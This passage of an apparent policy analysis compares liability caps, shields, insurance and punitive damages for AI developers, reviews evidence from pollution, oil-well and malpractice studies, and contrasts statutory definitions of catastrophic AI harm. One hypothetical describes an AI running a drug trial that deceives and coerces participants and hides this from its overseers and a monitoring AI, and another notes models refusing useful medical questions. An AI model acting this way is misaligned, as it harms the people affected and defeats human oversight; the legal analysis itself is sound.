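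A requirement to hold assets avoids this problem because the developer's own money remains at risk. But a $70 billion asset requirement would exclude nearly every developer, including some whose systems are worth the danger. Shavell similarly finds that the best insurance requirement may be well below the full harm, since some firms with worthwhile activities could not afford the premium. Private insurers may also be unwilling to cover so much. They provide only about $500 million in coverage for a nuclear accident in the United States, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026).

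### What the model leaves out

The figures above assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, so the precaution removes its whole 0.2% risk of having to pay. If courts required the precaution, a developer would take it if at least $30 billion were at stake for the company, half the amount needed under strict liability. This is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence. But courts would have to know which precautions to require. A developer that met the standard would also pay nothing for the remaining 0.1% risk, so negligence does little to discourage developers from running systems that are too dangerous to run at all.

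Fear of losing customers may make a developer careful even if it would owe little in damages. Trout argues that this pressure works better for accidents that hurt customers than for ones that hurt third parties, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt third parties. Studies of environmental harm also suggest that firms with few assets take less care.

Limited assets can also slightly increase a developer's incentive to take care. If an accident bankrupts the developer, any money already spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims. If the probability of such an accident is 0.1%, this reduces the expected cost of a $60 million precaution by only about $60,000.

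More seriously, developers can pass their liability costs on to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to operators. In this model, making the developer liable raises its access fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This result depends on the developer recovering its liability costs through those fees, which would be harder if a safer rival could charge less.

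### The case for a cap

Trout would set his catastrophe-only cap well above what developers could pay from their own funds, and would require insurance to cover it. For a developer with $20 billion, a fully insured cap of $70 billion would raise the amount at stake from $20 billion to $70 billion. His argument therefore doesn't support a $5 billion cap, or a cap without insurance.

His main reason for a cap is insurability. Insurers want to know the most they could lose, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. This is a good reason to limit compulsory insurance but a weaker reason to limit liability, because an insurer can set that bound in its own policy. American car insurance has limits even though the driver's liability usually has none. A law could similarly require $70 billion of insurance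 and leave the developer liable for the rest. In the example, the developer with $20 billion would then gain $90 million from the precaution, with $70 million coming from a lower premium and $20 million from protecting its own assets.

Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, because the risks are so large and uncertain. If an insurer could not tell whether the yearly probability of a full payout was 0.2% or 1%, the fair premium for $70 billion of cover could be from $140 million to $700 million, and insurers tend to charge extra for such uncertainty. A cap makes the developer's costs easier to predict by reducing the sum involved, but the accident itself remains just as hard to predict, and victims bear the losses above the cap.

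Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises the related concern that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection seems stronger when the victims are customers, who may pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, than when they are bystanders.

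Another argument for a cap is that developers cannot charge for all the good they do. Suppose a system brings $200 million a year in benefits, but the developer can collect only $120 million because others freely copy its discoveries. With the precaution, the system costs society $160 million a year, so running it is worthwhile. But a developer that was liable for all the harm, and able to pay, would bear that $160 million itself and keep the system off the market.

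With a $5 billion cap, the developer would run the system without the precaution, and the expected harm of $200 million a year would cancel the entire benefit. With full liability and an $80 million subsidy, the developer would run the system and take the precaution, leaving society $40 million better off. Weil (2024) recommends this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, with grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others. But legislators would have to identify those benefits and find the money, whereas a cap costs the government nothing at first.

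Full liability in one country might also drive developers to another. Weil accepts this risk in *The limits of liability* (2024). A foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in the country it left, but victims might be unable to collect damages if it kept few assets there.

Trout argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they develop. He reasons that when the risk is a very rare disaster, raising the potential liability further does little to increase spending on safety. This would be true if developers facing $200 billion in liability had already taken every useful precaution. But suppose a further precaution costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $1 trillion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would save society an expected $500 million a year, but a developer would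 pay for it only if it faced at least $600 billion in liability. With a $200 billion cap, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million a year.

Trout gives no data on which precautions exist at that scale, so his figure is best read as a conjecture. Less activity is also not necessarily a loss. Delaying a release by six months to test a model reduces activity but may also be the best precaution available.

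### The case against a cap

A cap is a subsidy that doesn't appear in any government budget. In the example, a $5 billion cap saves the developer with $80 billion $130 million a year by lowering its costs from $140 million to $10 million. Because the developer also stops taking the precaution, victims' expected uncompensated losses rise by $170 million, from $20 million to $190 million, leaving society $40 million worse off.

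The subsidy is also badly targeted. A developer whose system is twice as likely to cause a disaster gets roughly twice as much help, whether or not its system is more useful. The cap is worth only $30 million a year to the developer with $20 billion, because bankruptcy already protects it from most of the loss. The largest subsidy therefore goes to the richest developers, which are also the ones best able to pay victims. (How large such a subsidy has been for nuclear power is disputed.)

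Victims would recover 5% of their losses under the $5 billion cap. Without it, they would recover 20% from the poorer developer and 80% from the richer one. With an insured $70 billion cap, they would recover 70% from either. Shavell points out that a public fund, or insurance that people buy for themselves, could cover the rest of their losses. Neither would make the developer more careful unless the developer's contribution depended on its own risk.

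This distinction is central to Weil's objection to using the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law that limits liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for AI. He thinks a nuclear-style cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, he argues, so safety does not have to depend on operators' liability. No one can yet write rules that would make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The argument is strongest for harms that a developer and its insurer could pay for.

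### Charging for a disaster before it happens

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog (University of Oxford, 2025). No developer could pay for a disaster of that size, so even without a cap, developers would leave most of the harm out of their calculations. The post proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would also give them a reason to monitor each other.

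In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes instead to charge developers for that risk in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. They would pay punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish or deter.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so the court awards each participant a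 further $20 million in punitive damages.

Developers would then have a reason to prevent a catastrophe they could never pay for. But the sum is right only if every system that poses this risk first causes a smaller accident that reaches court. If only one in ten did, developers would expect to pay $200 million for each $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten.

Weil acknowledges that the scheme would fail if catastrophes came without any such warnings. He also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of small accident would also reduce that risk. This seems right in principle, but it gives the jury a second quantity that is very hard to estimate.

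American courts may also refuse to award such punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. They are also wary of punitive damages that far exceed compensation, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards with a ratio of 10 to 1 or more would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil notes that legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages. They could drop the malice requirement, but the due process limit would still apply.

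A liability cap could unintentionally interfere with Weil's scheme. Suppose a statute caps all damages at $1 billion, with an exception for events that kill more than 100 people. The clinical trial falls below that threshold, so the cap would cut the $2 billion award by more than half. The exception would lift the cap only after a catastrophe, when the developer might be unable to pay. A shield that applied only to catastrophes would leave the award intact. For Weil's approach to work, a general cap would have to exempt punitive damages as well as catastrophes.

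### Trout's reply

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's proposed use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate due process. He also doubts that lawyers could easily find small accidents that reveal a larger risk. He argues that courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely and miss much of the available information, so developers might find it less risky to invest in lawyers than in safety.

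His alternative, a compulsory state insurance scheme, would charge developers a fee for each large training run. An agency would describe possible disasters, estimate their cost, and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster is. To encourage honesty, the agency would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Since developers would want to understate their own risk, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

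In the model, the fee would equal p(x) × h, and neither the developer's assets nor a cap would limit it. The developer in the worked example would pay $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the precaution would save it the full $100 million that society gains. The fee would work even for a disaster that left no government able to pay, because it would then act as a tax on risk.

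But the fee rewards care only if the estimates reflect what each developer does. Trout criticises the fees in the American nuclear scheme because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely. One of his own sample questions is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answer would have much the same fault, because it would encourage smaller models but not safer ones. The survey would have to cover individual developers, and outside experts may know little about their precautions.

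Weil replies to critics of his damages formula that any policy for reducing AI risk needs some estimate of the size of the risk. He adds that a jury would have better information than a regulator because it could examine how a particular system had failed. But the jury would have this advantage only after an accident, while Trout's fee would apply from the first training run.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he combined punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. He and Trout thus agree that developers should have to pay for risk before a disaster, but Weil rejects the cap that Trout thinks insurance needs.

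## Evidence on whether limited liability makes firms less careful

In the standard model, a company takes less care when the law, or its own lack of money, limits what it can lose. Nobody can test this directly for AI, because no AI developer has operated under a statutory cap for catastrophes. The best available evidence comes from American factories, oil producers and hospitals, where a court or legislature changed how much the people in charge stood to lose.

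### Parent companies and factory pollution

A company that owns a factory through a subsidiary can usually lose only what the subsidiary is worth. A 1980 federal law, commonly called Superfund, put that protection in doubt. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to the site's "owners or operators". Some federal appeals courts treated a parent company as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Others made parents pay only if they had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

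The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), holding that a parent company was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The subsidiary still owed the full cost of a clean-up, but for the parent the ruling worked much like a general cap equal to the subsidiary's assets. About half the plants in the EPA's records were in regions where parent companies had not had this protection before.

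*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared those plants with plants in regions that already had the narrow test, using records from 1994 to 2003. Its main estimates rely on comparisons among plants with the same parent company and among plants that used the same chemicals, so a company-wide policy change or a general move away from one chemical could not explain the result.

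Ground pollution, Superfund's main target, rose by 5% to 9% relative to the comparison plants in the five years after the ruling. For plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17%. Plants also became roughly 15% to 35% less likely, depending on the estimate, to modify equipment and processes to reduce waste. Production and employment did not detectably change, so the companies seem to have polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more.

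Other explanations fit the data less well. Plants without parent companies showed no increase, although they were in the same regions. Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups rarely address, did not clearly change either. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling.

The main weakness is in the pollution data. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution at all, so the result comes from a minority of plants. Among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling, Akey and Appel still found a rise of 7.5% to 9.6%. But they measured pounds of chemicals, which is a poor measure of the damage the extra pollution did.

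Pollution rose even though a separate federal law regulated waste disposal at working plants throughout this period. This is some evidence against the idea that a developer's liability can safely be reduced once it has safety rules to follow, though the waste law was not designed for sites whose owners had gone bankrupt. The study is also relevant to AI companies that are part of larger groups, such as Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet.

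### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

A law passed in Texas in 2001 exposed oil and gas producers to more of the costs they caused. An operator is supposed to plug a well that stops producing, to keep it from contaminating groundwater, but a small company could instead go out of business and abandon its wells. The law required every producer to post a bond, either by depositing its own assets with the state or by paying an insurer to guarantee the clean-up costs. Insurers charged more to companies with weak finances or poor safety records.

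Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned each producer's renewal month long before, so similar producers became subject to the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety. Boomhower used these dates to estimate how the rule affected production in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). He measured how many producers left the industry by comparing renewals just before the rule began with renewals just after.

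The share of companies leaving rose from about 10% to about 16%. Almost all of the increase came from smaller producers, as Boomhower's estimates by company size show:

| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
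| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

(Each year runs from March to February.)

Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed in the industry cut their output by about 5%. The number of unplugged wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that violations of water protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones.

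The environmental estimates are less certain than the production estimates because they mainly compare Texas before and after the rule, and other changes in those years could account for part of the improvement. It is also unclear how much more careful individual companies became, because those with the worst records were the most likely to leave, and most of their production passed to larger companies with better records. That was good for groundwater, but an AI policy that worked the same way would make AI safer mostly by closing developers down.

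Small producers in Texas were already liable for the full cost of plugging their wells, with no cap, but many avoided paying through bankruptcy until the state required financial security. The case therefore supports Shavell's argument for compulsory insurance and counts against the ARCH Act's omission of it.

An older study by Alberini and Austin, which Boomhower summarises, supports the same conclusion. Toxic accidents were less common in states with strict liability than in states that required proof of negligence, except among the smallest firms. But the two groups of states may differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than either of the newer studies.

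Companies can also get around rules of this kind. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be sold to low-revenue companies. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells but is less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could try something similar by selling an ageing model to a company with few assets, unless the law kept the original developer liable.

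### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states place general caps on what patients can win for pain and suffering (non-economic damages) from negligent doctors and hospitals. Patients can still recover their medical bills and lost income.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared five states that adopted caps on malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. Preventable injuries to hospital patients, as measured by Patient Safety Indicators, became more common after the caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, note that the increase was in non-fatal incidents and that deaths did not detectably change. The main weakness of Zabinski and Black's study is that only five states changed their laws, and they chose to do so. States often adopt caps when malpractice claims or insurance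 premiums are rising, and hospitals in those states may have been changing for other reasons.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used similar measures of quality with records from a national hospital survey and found no evidence that care got worse after states capped damages. The two results may be compatible, because a study that finds no effect may lack the data to detect a small one, and Zabinski and Black had a very large data set.

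Frakes and Jena found evidence that the quality of treatment improved in states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began holding them to national standards. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the gains came in areas where quality had been low. If AI developers respond in the same way, how careful they are may depend heavily on whether courts require only what other developers already do or something stricter, a choice that a liability cap would not affect.

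Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on non-economic damages generally do not harm patients. Outside obstetrics, most of the studies that could support a causal claim found no change in patients' outcomes. Two found improvements and two found harm, one of them by Zabinski and Black. Caps also tended to reduce treatment, which the reviewers take as a sign that doctors had been providing unnecessary care to protect themselves from lawsuits. An AI developer facing unlimited liability might take similarly wasteful precautions, such as making its model refuse to answer useful medical questions.

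The review has not been peer-reviewed, and a hospital association paid for the research, though the authors say the views are their own. It also mostly counts results for and against, without giving more weight to the studies best able to detect an effect.

The review also covers doctors on American military bases, who are immune from malpractice suits by their active-duty patients. Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity led to fewer diagnostic tests. In a separate study of childbirth, they found no evidence of worse outcomes for mothers or babies. But professional pride and military discipline may keep these doctors careful, and a company deciding how much to spend on safety may have no equivalent.

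Malpractice caps are a weak test of limited liability. Most doctors carry insurance, so a cap mainly saves the insurer money, and a lawsuit still takes up the doctor's time and harms their reputation. Limits on damages for pain and suffering had little effect on hospital care, but it would be risky to conclude from this that a cap removing most of what victims could claim is harmless.

The evidence on whether tort law makes drivers more careful is also mixed after nearly a dozen studies, according to an essay in Jotwell, an online law journal.

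### Rich developers and rare disasters

The leading AI developers are far larger than the Texas companies that changed their behaviour. Four-fifths of Texas producers took in less than about $1 million a year, and the largest fifth barely reacted to the bond rule. This might suggest that a cap would not affect a big AI developer either.

But the important factor in the model is the size of the harm relative to the company's assets. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The middle fifth of Texas producers took in between $86,000 and $251,000 a year, so abandoning a few wells could save them more than a year's revenue. A large oil company could easily pay such a bill and could not expect to escape it through bankruptcy. An AI developer with $20 billion in assets would be in the small producer's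 position if it caused a $100 billion accident. The pollution study also gives little reason to expect large companies to ignore their liability, since plants with publicly traded parents reacted most.

The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. A factory manager knows roughly how much waste new equipment would prevent, and an insurer can look up how often a driller has broken the rules. No comparable information exists for AI systems that cause mass deaths. A developer that ignores a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster would take the same precautions with or without a cap. Or its executives might fear such a disaster for reasons unrelated to damages. These studies cannot show which is more likely, and it would be a mistake to assume that a cap would raise the probability of a catastrophe by the same 5% to 9% that pollution rose.

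The evidence applies more directly to the smaller harms that AI systems may cause often, such as bad medical advice or damage by a careless agent. This is a problem for a general cap with an exception for catastrophes, because the exception would restore full liability for the events on which these studies provide the least evidence, while the cap would still apply to harms much closer to the ones they measured. A cap higher than nearly all ordinary claims would do little to weaken care, but one low enough to reduce many of them would carry more of the risk that Akey and Appel found in factories.

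## How to define catastrophic harm

A harm exception and a catastrophe-only shield both need a legal line between an ordinary accident and a catastrophe. Legislators have to choose which losses count, how large they must be, and whether to combine losses from separate events and over what period. They also have to settle how closely the AI model must be connected to the harm and who decides whether an event qualifies.

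No AI accident has tested these choices yet. Baker Botts concluded in November 2026 that no incident disclosed by leading developers had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

### Five definitions

Illinois SB 3444 and the ARCH Act use their definitions to determine liability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses its definition for safety planning and incident reporting (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same wording (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The draft AEGIS Act, which Anthropic has circulated in Congress, would use a similar threshold to decide when a judge may halt a model. That draft is private, so the terms below come from Politico's reporting, as summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety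 Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Other losses | Period and adding up | Link to the model | Who decides | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | "death or serious injury of 100 or more people" | "at least $1,000,000,000 of damages to rights in property" | Not stated | "caused or materially enabled"; must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime | Not stated, so the court hearing the claim | Liability (shield) |
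| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, or "substantial physical injury or illness" to 500 people | Over $1 billion of "damage to property"; "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" | Deaths and injuries: a single event or any 12 months. Property: any 12 months | "caused by an AI model"; any kind of event | Not stated, so the court hearing the claim | Liability (strict, no cap) |
| California SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | Over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | "a single incident" | "materially contribute"; must involve expert-level help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or listed crime, or a model evading control | The developer first; the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews its reports | Safety plans and reporting |
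| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The developer first; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the act | Safety plans and reporting |
| AEGIS Act (draft, as reported) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage | A "foreseeable, imminent" risk; no rule on adding up reported | Must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Halting a model |

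The numbers are alike partly because legislators borrow from each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the current US bills it compared set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion. Bargaining seems to have influenced the exact figure at least as much as evidence did. An early committee analysis for the California State Assembly put SB 53's threshold at more than 100 deaths, and a later analysis for the Assembly put it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. New York made a similar change. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original act prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people.

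Some of the remaining differences matter more than the headline number. SB 3444 and SB 53 count deaths and serious injuries together, whereas the ARCH Act, which campaigners wrote to help victims, counts them separately. An accident that killed 60 people and seriously injured 300 would meet the casualty threshold in the first two texts but not in the ARCH Act.

Whether a harm counts as catastrophic can depend more on the kind of event than on its size. Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses makes the same mistake in many hospitals and kills 300 patients. The ARCH Act would treat this as a catastrophe. SB 53 probably would not, because the system did not help with a weapon, commit any of the listed crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) or escape anyone's control. Under SB 3444, the answer would depend on whether a human who made the same mistake would be criminally negligent, and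 on whether the doctors' involvement counted as "meaningful human intervention".

### Why the purpose of the definition matters

A broad definition of catastrophic harm helps victims if it triggers strict liability or lifts a cap, but hurts them if it triggers a shield, because the shield then blocks more of their claims. SB 3444's definition triggers a shield. If a legislature copied it into a harm exception, developers would have to argue for a narrow reading instead of a broad one, and victims' lawyers would have to do the opposite.

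Thresholds written for reporting are also poorly suited to liability. If a California developer wrongly decides that an incident falls below the reporting threshold, the state doesn't receive a report and the developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A similar mistake in a liability case could change what a developer owes its victims by more than $1 billion.

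Reporting rules can cover more incidents than liability rules, because a near miss gives a regulator useful information even though nobody can claim damages for it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident that kills even one person. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury.

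A power to halt a model needs another threshold, because the judge has to predict the harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would fall below Anthropic's threshold. If that damage occurred, ordinary liability would still apply. Anthropic's own proposals also treat the threshold and liability separately. Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53's, but added that complying with a federal safety regime should not in itself give a developer immunity under state law.

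### Two accidents on either side of the line

Any fixed threshold treats similar accidents differently. Suppose a law defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of property damage. One AI accident kills 90 people and does $900 million of property damage, and another kills 120 people and damages no property. Both meet the law's other conditions, nobody else is hurt in either, and courts award $10 million for each death. Only the second accident counts as a catastrophe, although the first causes more total harm ($1.8 billion compared with $1.2 billion).

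| Rule | 90 deaths and $900 million of property damage | 120 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Shield for catastrophes | $1.8 billion | Nothing |
| General cap of $500 million, with no exception | $500 million | $500 million |
| General cap of $500 million, lifted for catastrophes | $500 million | $1.2 billion |
| Graduated limit (explained below) | $1.55 billion | $950 million |

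Under the shield, the families of the 120 people killed recover nothing, although their accident killed more people than the other one. They recover in full under the harm exception, while the victims of the other accident share $500 million, about 28% of their losses.

The accident with 90 deaths is also the more expensive of the two, but it is not legally a catastrophe because it falls just short of both tests, and deaths and property damage do not count towards the same total. A single test in money would avoid this. If each death counted as $10 million, both accidents would exceed $1 billion. However, the legislature would then have to put a price on a life in the statute, which it can avoid by counting deaths separately.

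A shield can also leave a developer owing more if it takes a precaution that makes an accident smaller. Suppose an emergency cut-off would have limited the second accident to 90 deaths. Under full liability, the cut-off would save the developer $300 million, which is the value of the lives saved. Under the shield, the developer would owe $900 million with the cut-off and nothing without it. The conduct exception for recklessness might apply to a developer that left out the cut-off for this reason, but the families would have to prove it.

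The harm exception has the opposite problem. The cut-off would save the developer $700 million, because the cap would apply to the accident again. A better cut-off that limited the deaths to 60 would save nothing more, since the claims would still exceed $500 million. Developers would have a strong reason to keep accidents below the threshold but little reason to make them any smaller.

After an accident, the two sides would dispute how many deaths the model caused. Suppose it certainly caused 99, and a court has to decide whether it also caused the death of someone who was already seriously ill. Counting that death would cut the developer's total bill from $990 million to zero under the shield, but raise it from $500 million to $1 billion under the exception. Under the shield, families would therefore have to argue that the last death was unrelated to the accident, while the developer argued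 that its model was to blame.

### Graduated limits

A legislature can remove the jump by applying different rates to successive bands of harm, as an income tax does. Suppose the developer pays for all of the first $500 million of harm, half of the next $500 million and everything above $1 billion. For total harm h of at least $1 billion, it owes:

$500 million + ½ × $500 million + (h − $1 billion) = h − $250 million

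It therefore owes $1.55 billion for the accident with 90 deaths and property damage, and $950 million for the one with 120 deaths. The disputed hundredth death would cost it $5 million, too little to justify years of litigation. The cut-off that reduces 120 deaths to 90 would save it $250 million, close to the $300 million of harm prevented, and the better cut-off would save a further $150 million.

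This rule limits the developer's discount to $250 million but doesn't limit its total liability. It is a mild version of a general cap with a harm exception, and it may be of little use to developers who want to know the most they could owe. A legislature could give them more relief by making them pay only half of everything above $500 million, but victims of the largest disasters would then recover the smallest share of their losses. Courts would also still have to value all the harm, which they could avoid under a flat cap if the harm clearly exceeded it.

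A liability shield that covers only catastrophes lets a developer pay less for a worse accident, even if the shield is phased in gradually. If the developer pays in full for harm below a threshold and nothing for harm far above it, the amount it owes must fall somewhere in between. Spreading that fall over a wider range of harm would only reduce how much each disputed death changes the amount.

### Many small harms from one model

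Chatbots and AI agents can injure people one at a time, in different places and months apart. Under the ARCH Act, casualties from a developer's models are added together over "any" 12 months rather than a calendar year, so 55 deaths between October and December would count together with 50 between January and March. The test for property damage doesn't mention combining harm from several models, so if two models each did $600 million of damage, a court might well keep the totals separate.

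Adding up deaths prevents a developer from escaping a rule for catastrophes merely because its victims died separately. But it also treats a product as more dangerous because more people use it. Suppose two chatbots each cause one death a year for every 5 million users. The one with 50 million users causes 10 deaths a year, and the one with 600 million causes 120. Only the second developer faces strict liability, although its product is no more dangerous to any one user. There is a case for this result, since the second product does 12 times as much harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the ARCH Act's reasoning that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, because abnormal danger depends on the activity and not the number of customers.

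Victims would also have to wait to learn which rule applies to them. A family that settles a weak negligence claim after the fortieth death cannot know whether the death toll will reach a hundred within the year. The Future of Life Institute partly addresses this by giving victims six years to sue from when they discover, or should have discovered, the injury.

Counting separate harms together is much more dangerous for victims under a liability shield. The Illinois General Assembly bill sets no time period for the harms and does not say they must come from a single event. If a chatbot helped 100 users to kill themselves over several years, the developer could argue that the deaths together were one critical harm, because assisting a suicide is a crime in many states. A court might reject this by reading the bill as covering only single disasters, or by treating the users' part in the conversations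 as human intervention. If the court accepted the argument, the hundredth death would end the claims of the other 99 families.

SB 53's phrase "a single incident" avoids this but leaves open what counts as one incident. If copies of one AI agent broke into 300 companies over a weekend and did $4 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a developer that wanted to stay under the threshold would count the break-ins as 300 separate incidents.

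Insurers have fought over whether related losses count as one event or several. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, which had about $3.5 billion of cover per "occurrence", argued that two planes meant two occurrences. The courts counted one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, largely because the insurers had agreed to different wording. One policy form treated all losses from one cause, or a series of similar causes, as a single occurrence. Reinsurance contracts often count all losses from a storm within 72 hours as one event.

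An AI statute could combine the two methods, for example by treating all harm from the same flaw in the same model within 30 days as one event. The weekend of break-ins would then count as one event, while unrelated injuries to chatbot users would count separately. A legislature could add another rule for harm that accumulates slowly, preferably one based on the rate of injury per user.

### Financial loss and infrastructure

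The largest losses from an AI failure could involve no injuries or broken property. Lawyers call losses of this kind, such as lost sales during an outage, pure financial loss. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the largest American firms $5.4 billion, mostly in lost business and recovery costs. No AI model caused that outage, but an AI agent that writes and installs software could cause a similar one.

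Whether such an event would exceed $1 billion in "property" damage depends on the wording. California and New York define property to include intangible property, which should cover stolen cryptocurrency and perhaps destroyed data. Lost ticket sales are harder to count as property. SB 3444's phrase "rights in property" is no clearer, and the ARCH Act does not define property. The FRONTIER Act excludes losses in share value. Without that exclusion, bad news about a developer could count as a catastrophe if it reduced the value of the developer's shares by $1 billion.

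A harm exception could sensibly count lost business when deciding whether an event was catastrophic, but still restrict claims to injuries and property damage. American courts generally reject negligence claims for pure financial loss, partly because one outage can affect an almost unlimited number of businesses. Under a shield, however, counting financial loss would make victims worse off, because an airline's lost revenue could push an event over the threshold and bar the claims of a few people injured in it.

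The ARCH Act covers many outages through its infrastructure test, which sets no minimum for people affected, duration or dollar losses. Critical infrastructure includes systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, as well as systems vital to a single state. A six-day failure of the power grid would clearly qualify. If an AI agent disabled a regional hospital network for an afternoon, the outage might or might not qualify, and that would decide whether the developer was strictly liable. The act also leaves it unclear whether a business could then recover its lost sales.

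A definition of catastrophic harm could measure service outages in the units that existing reporting rules use. American electric utilities must report an incident that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. Telecommunications companies must report many outages that last at least 30 minutes and total at least 900,000 user-minutes, the number of users affected multiplied by the minutes without service. A liability threshold would need to be far higher.

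Dollar thresholds also fall in real value unless the law adjusts them for inflation, which neither Illinois's SB 3444 nor the ARCH Act does. With inflation of 3% a year, $1 billion would buy after 20 years what about $550 million buys today. Over time, SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for smaller disasters, while the ARCH Act would impose strict liability for them.

### Weapons and other people's crimes

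The required link between the model and the harm matters most when someone else commits the crime, such as when a terrorist group uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people.

Under SB 3444, the developer would be protected if its model "materially enabled" the deaths. The developer would therefore, oddly, want to prove that its model was useful to the terrorists. The families would have to argue that the model contributed too little for the developer to be protected but enough for it to be liable in negligence, and the range between those two thresholds may be very narrow.

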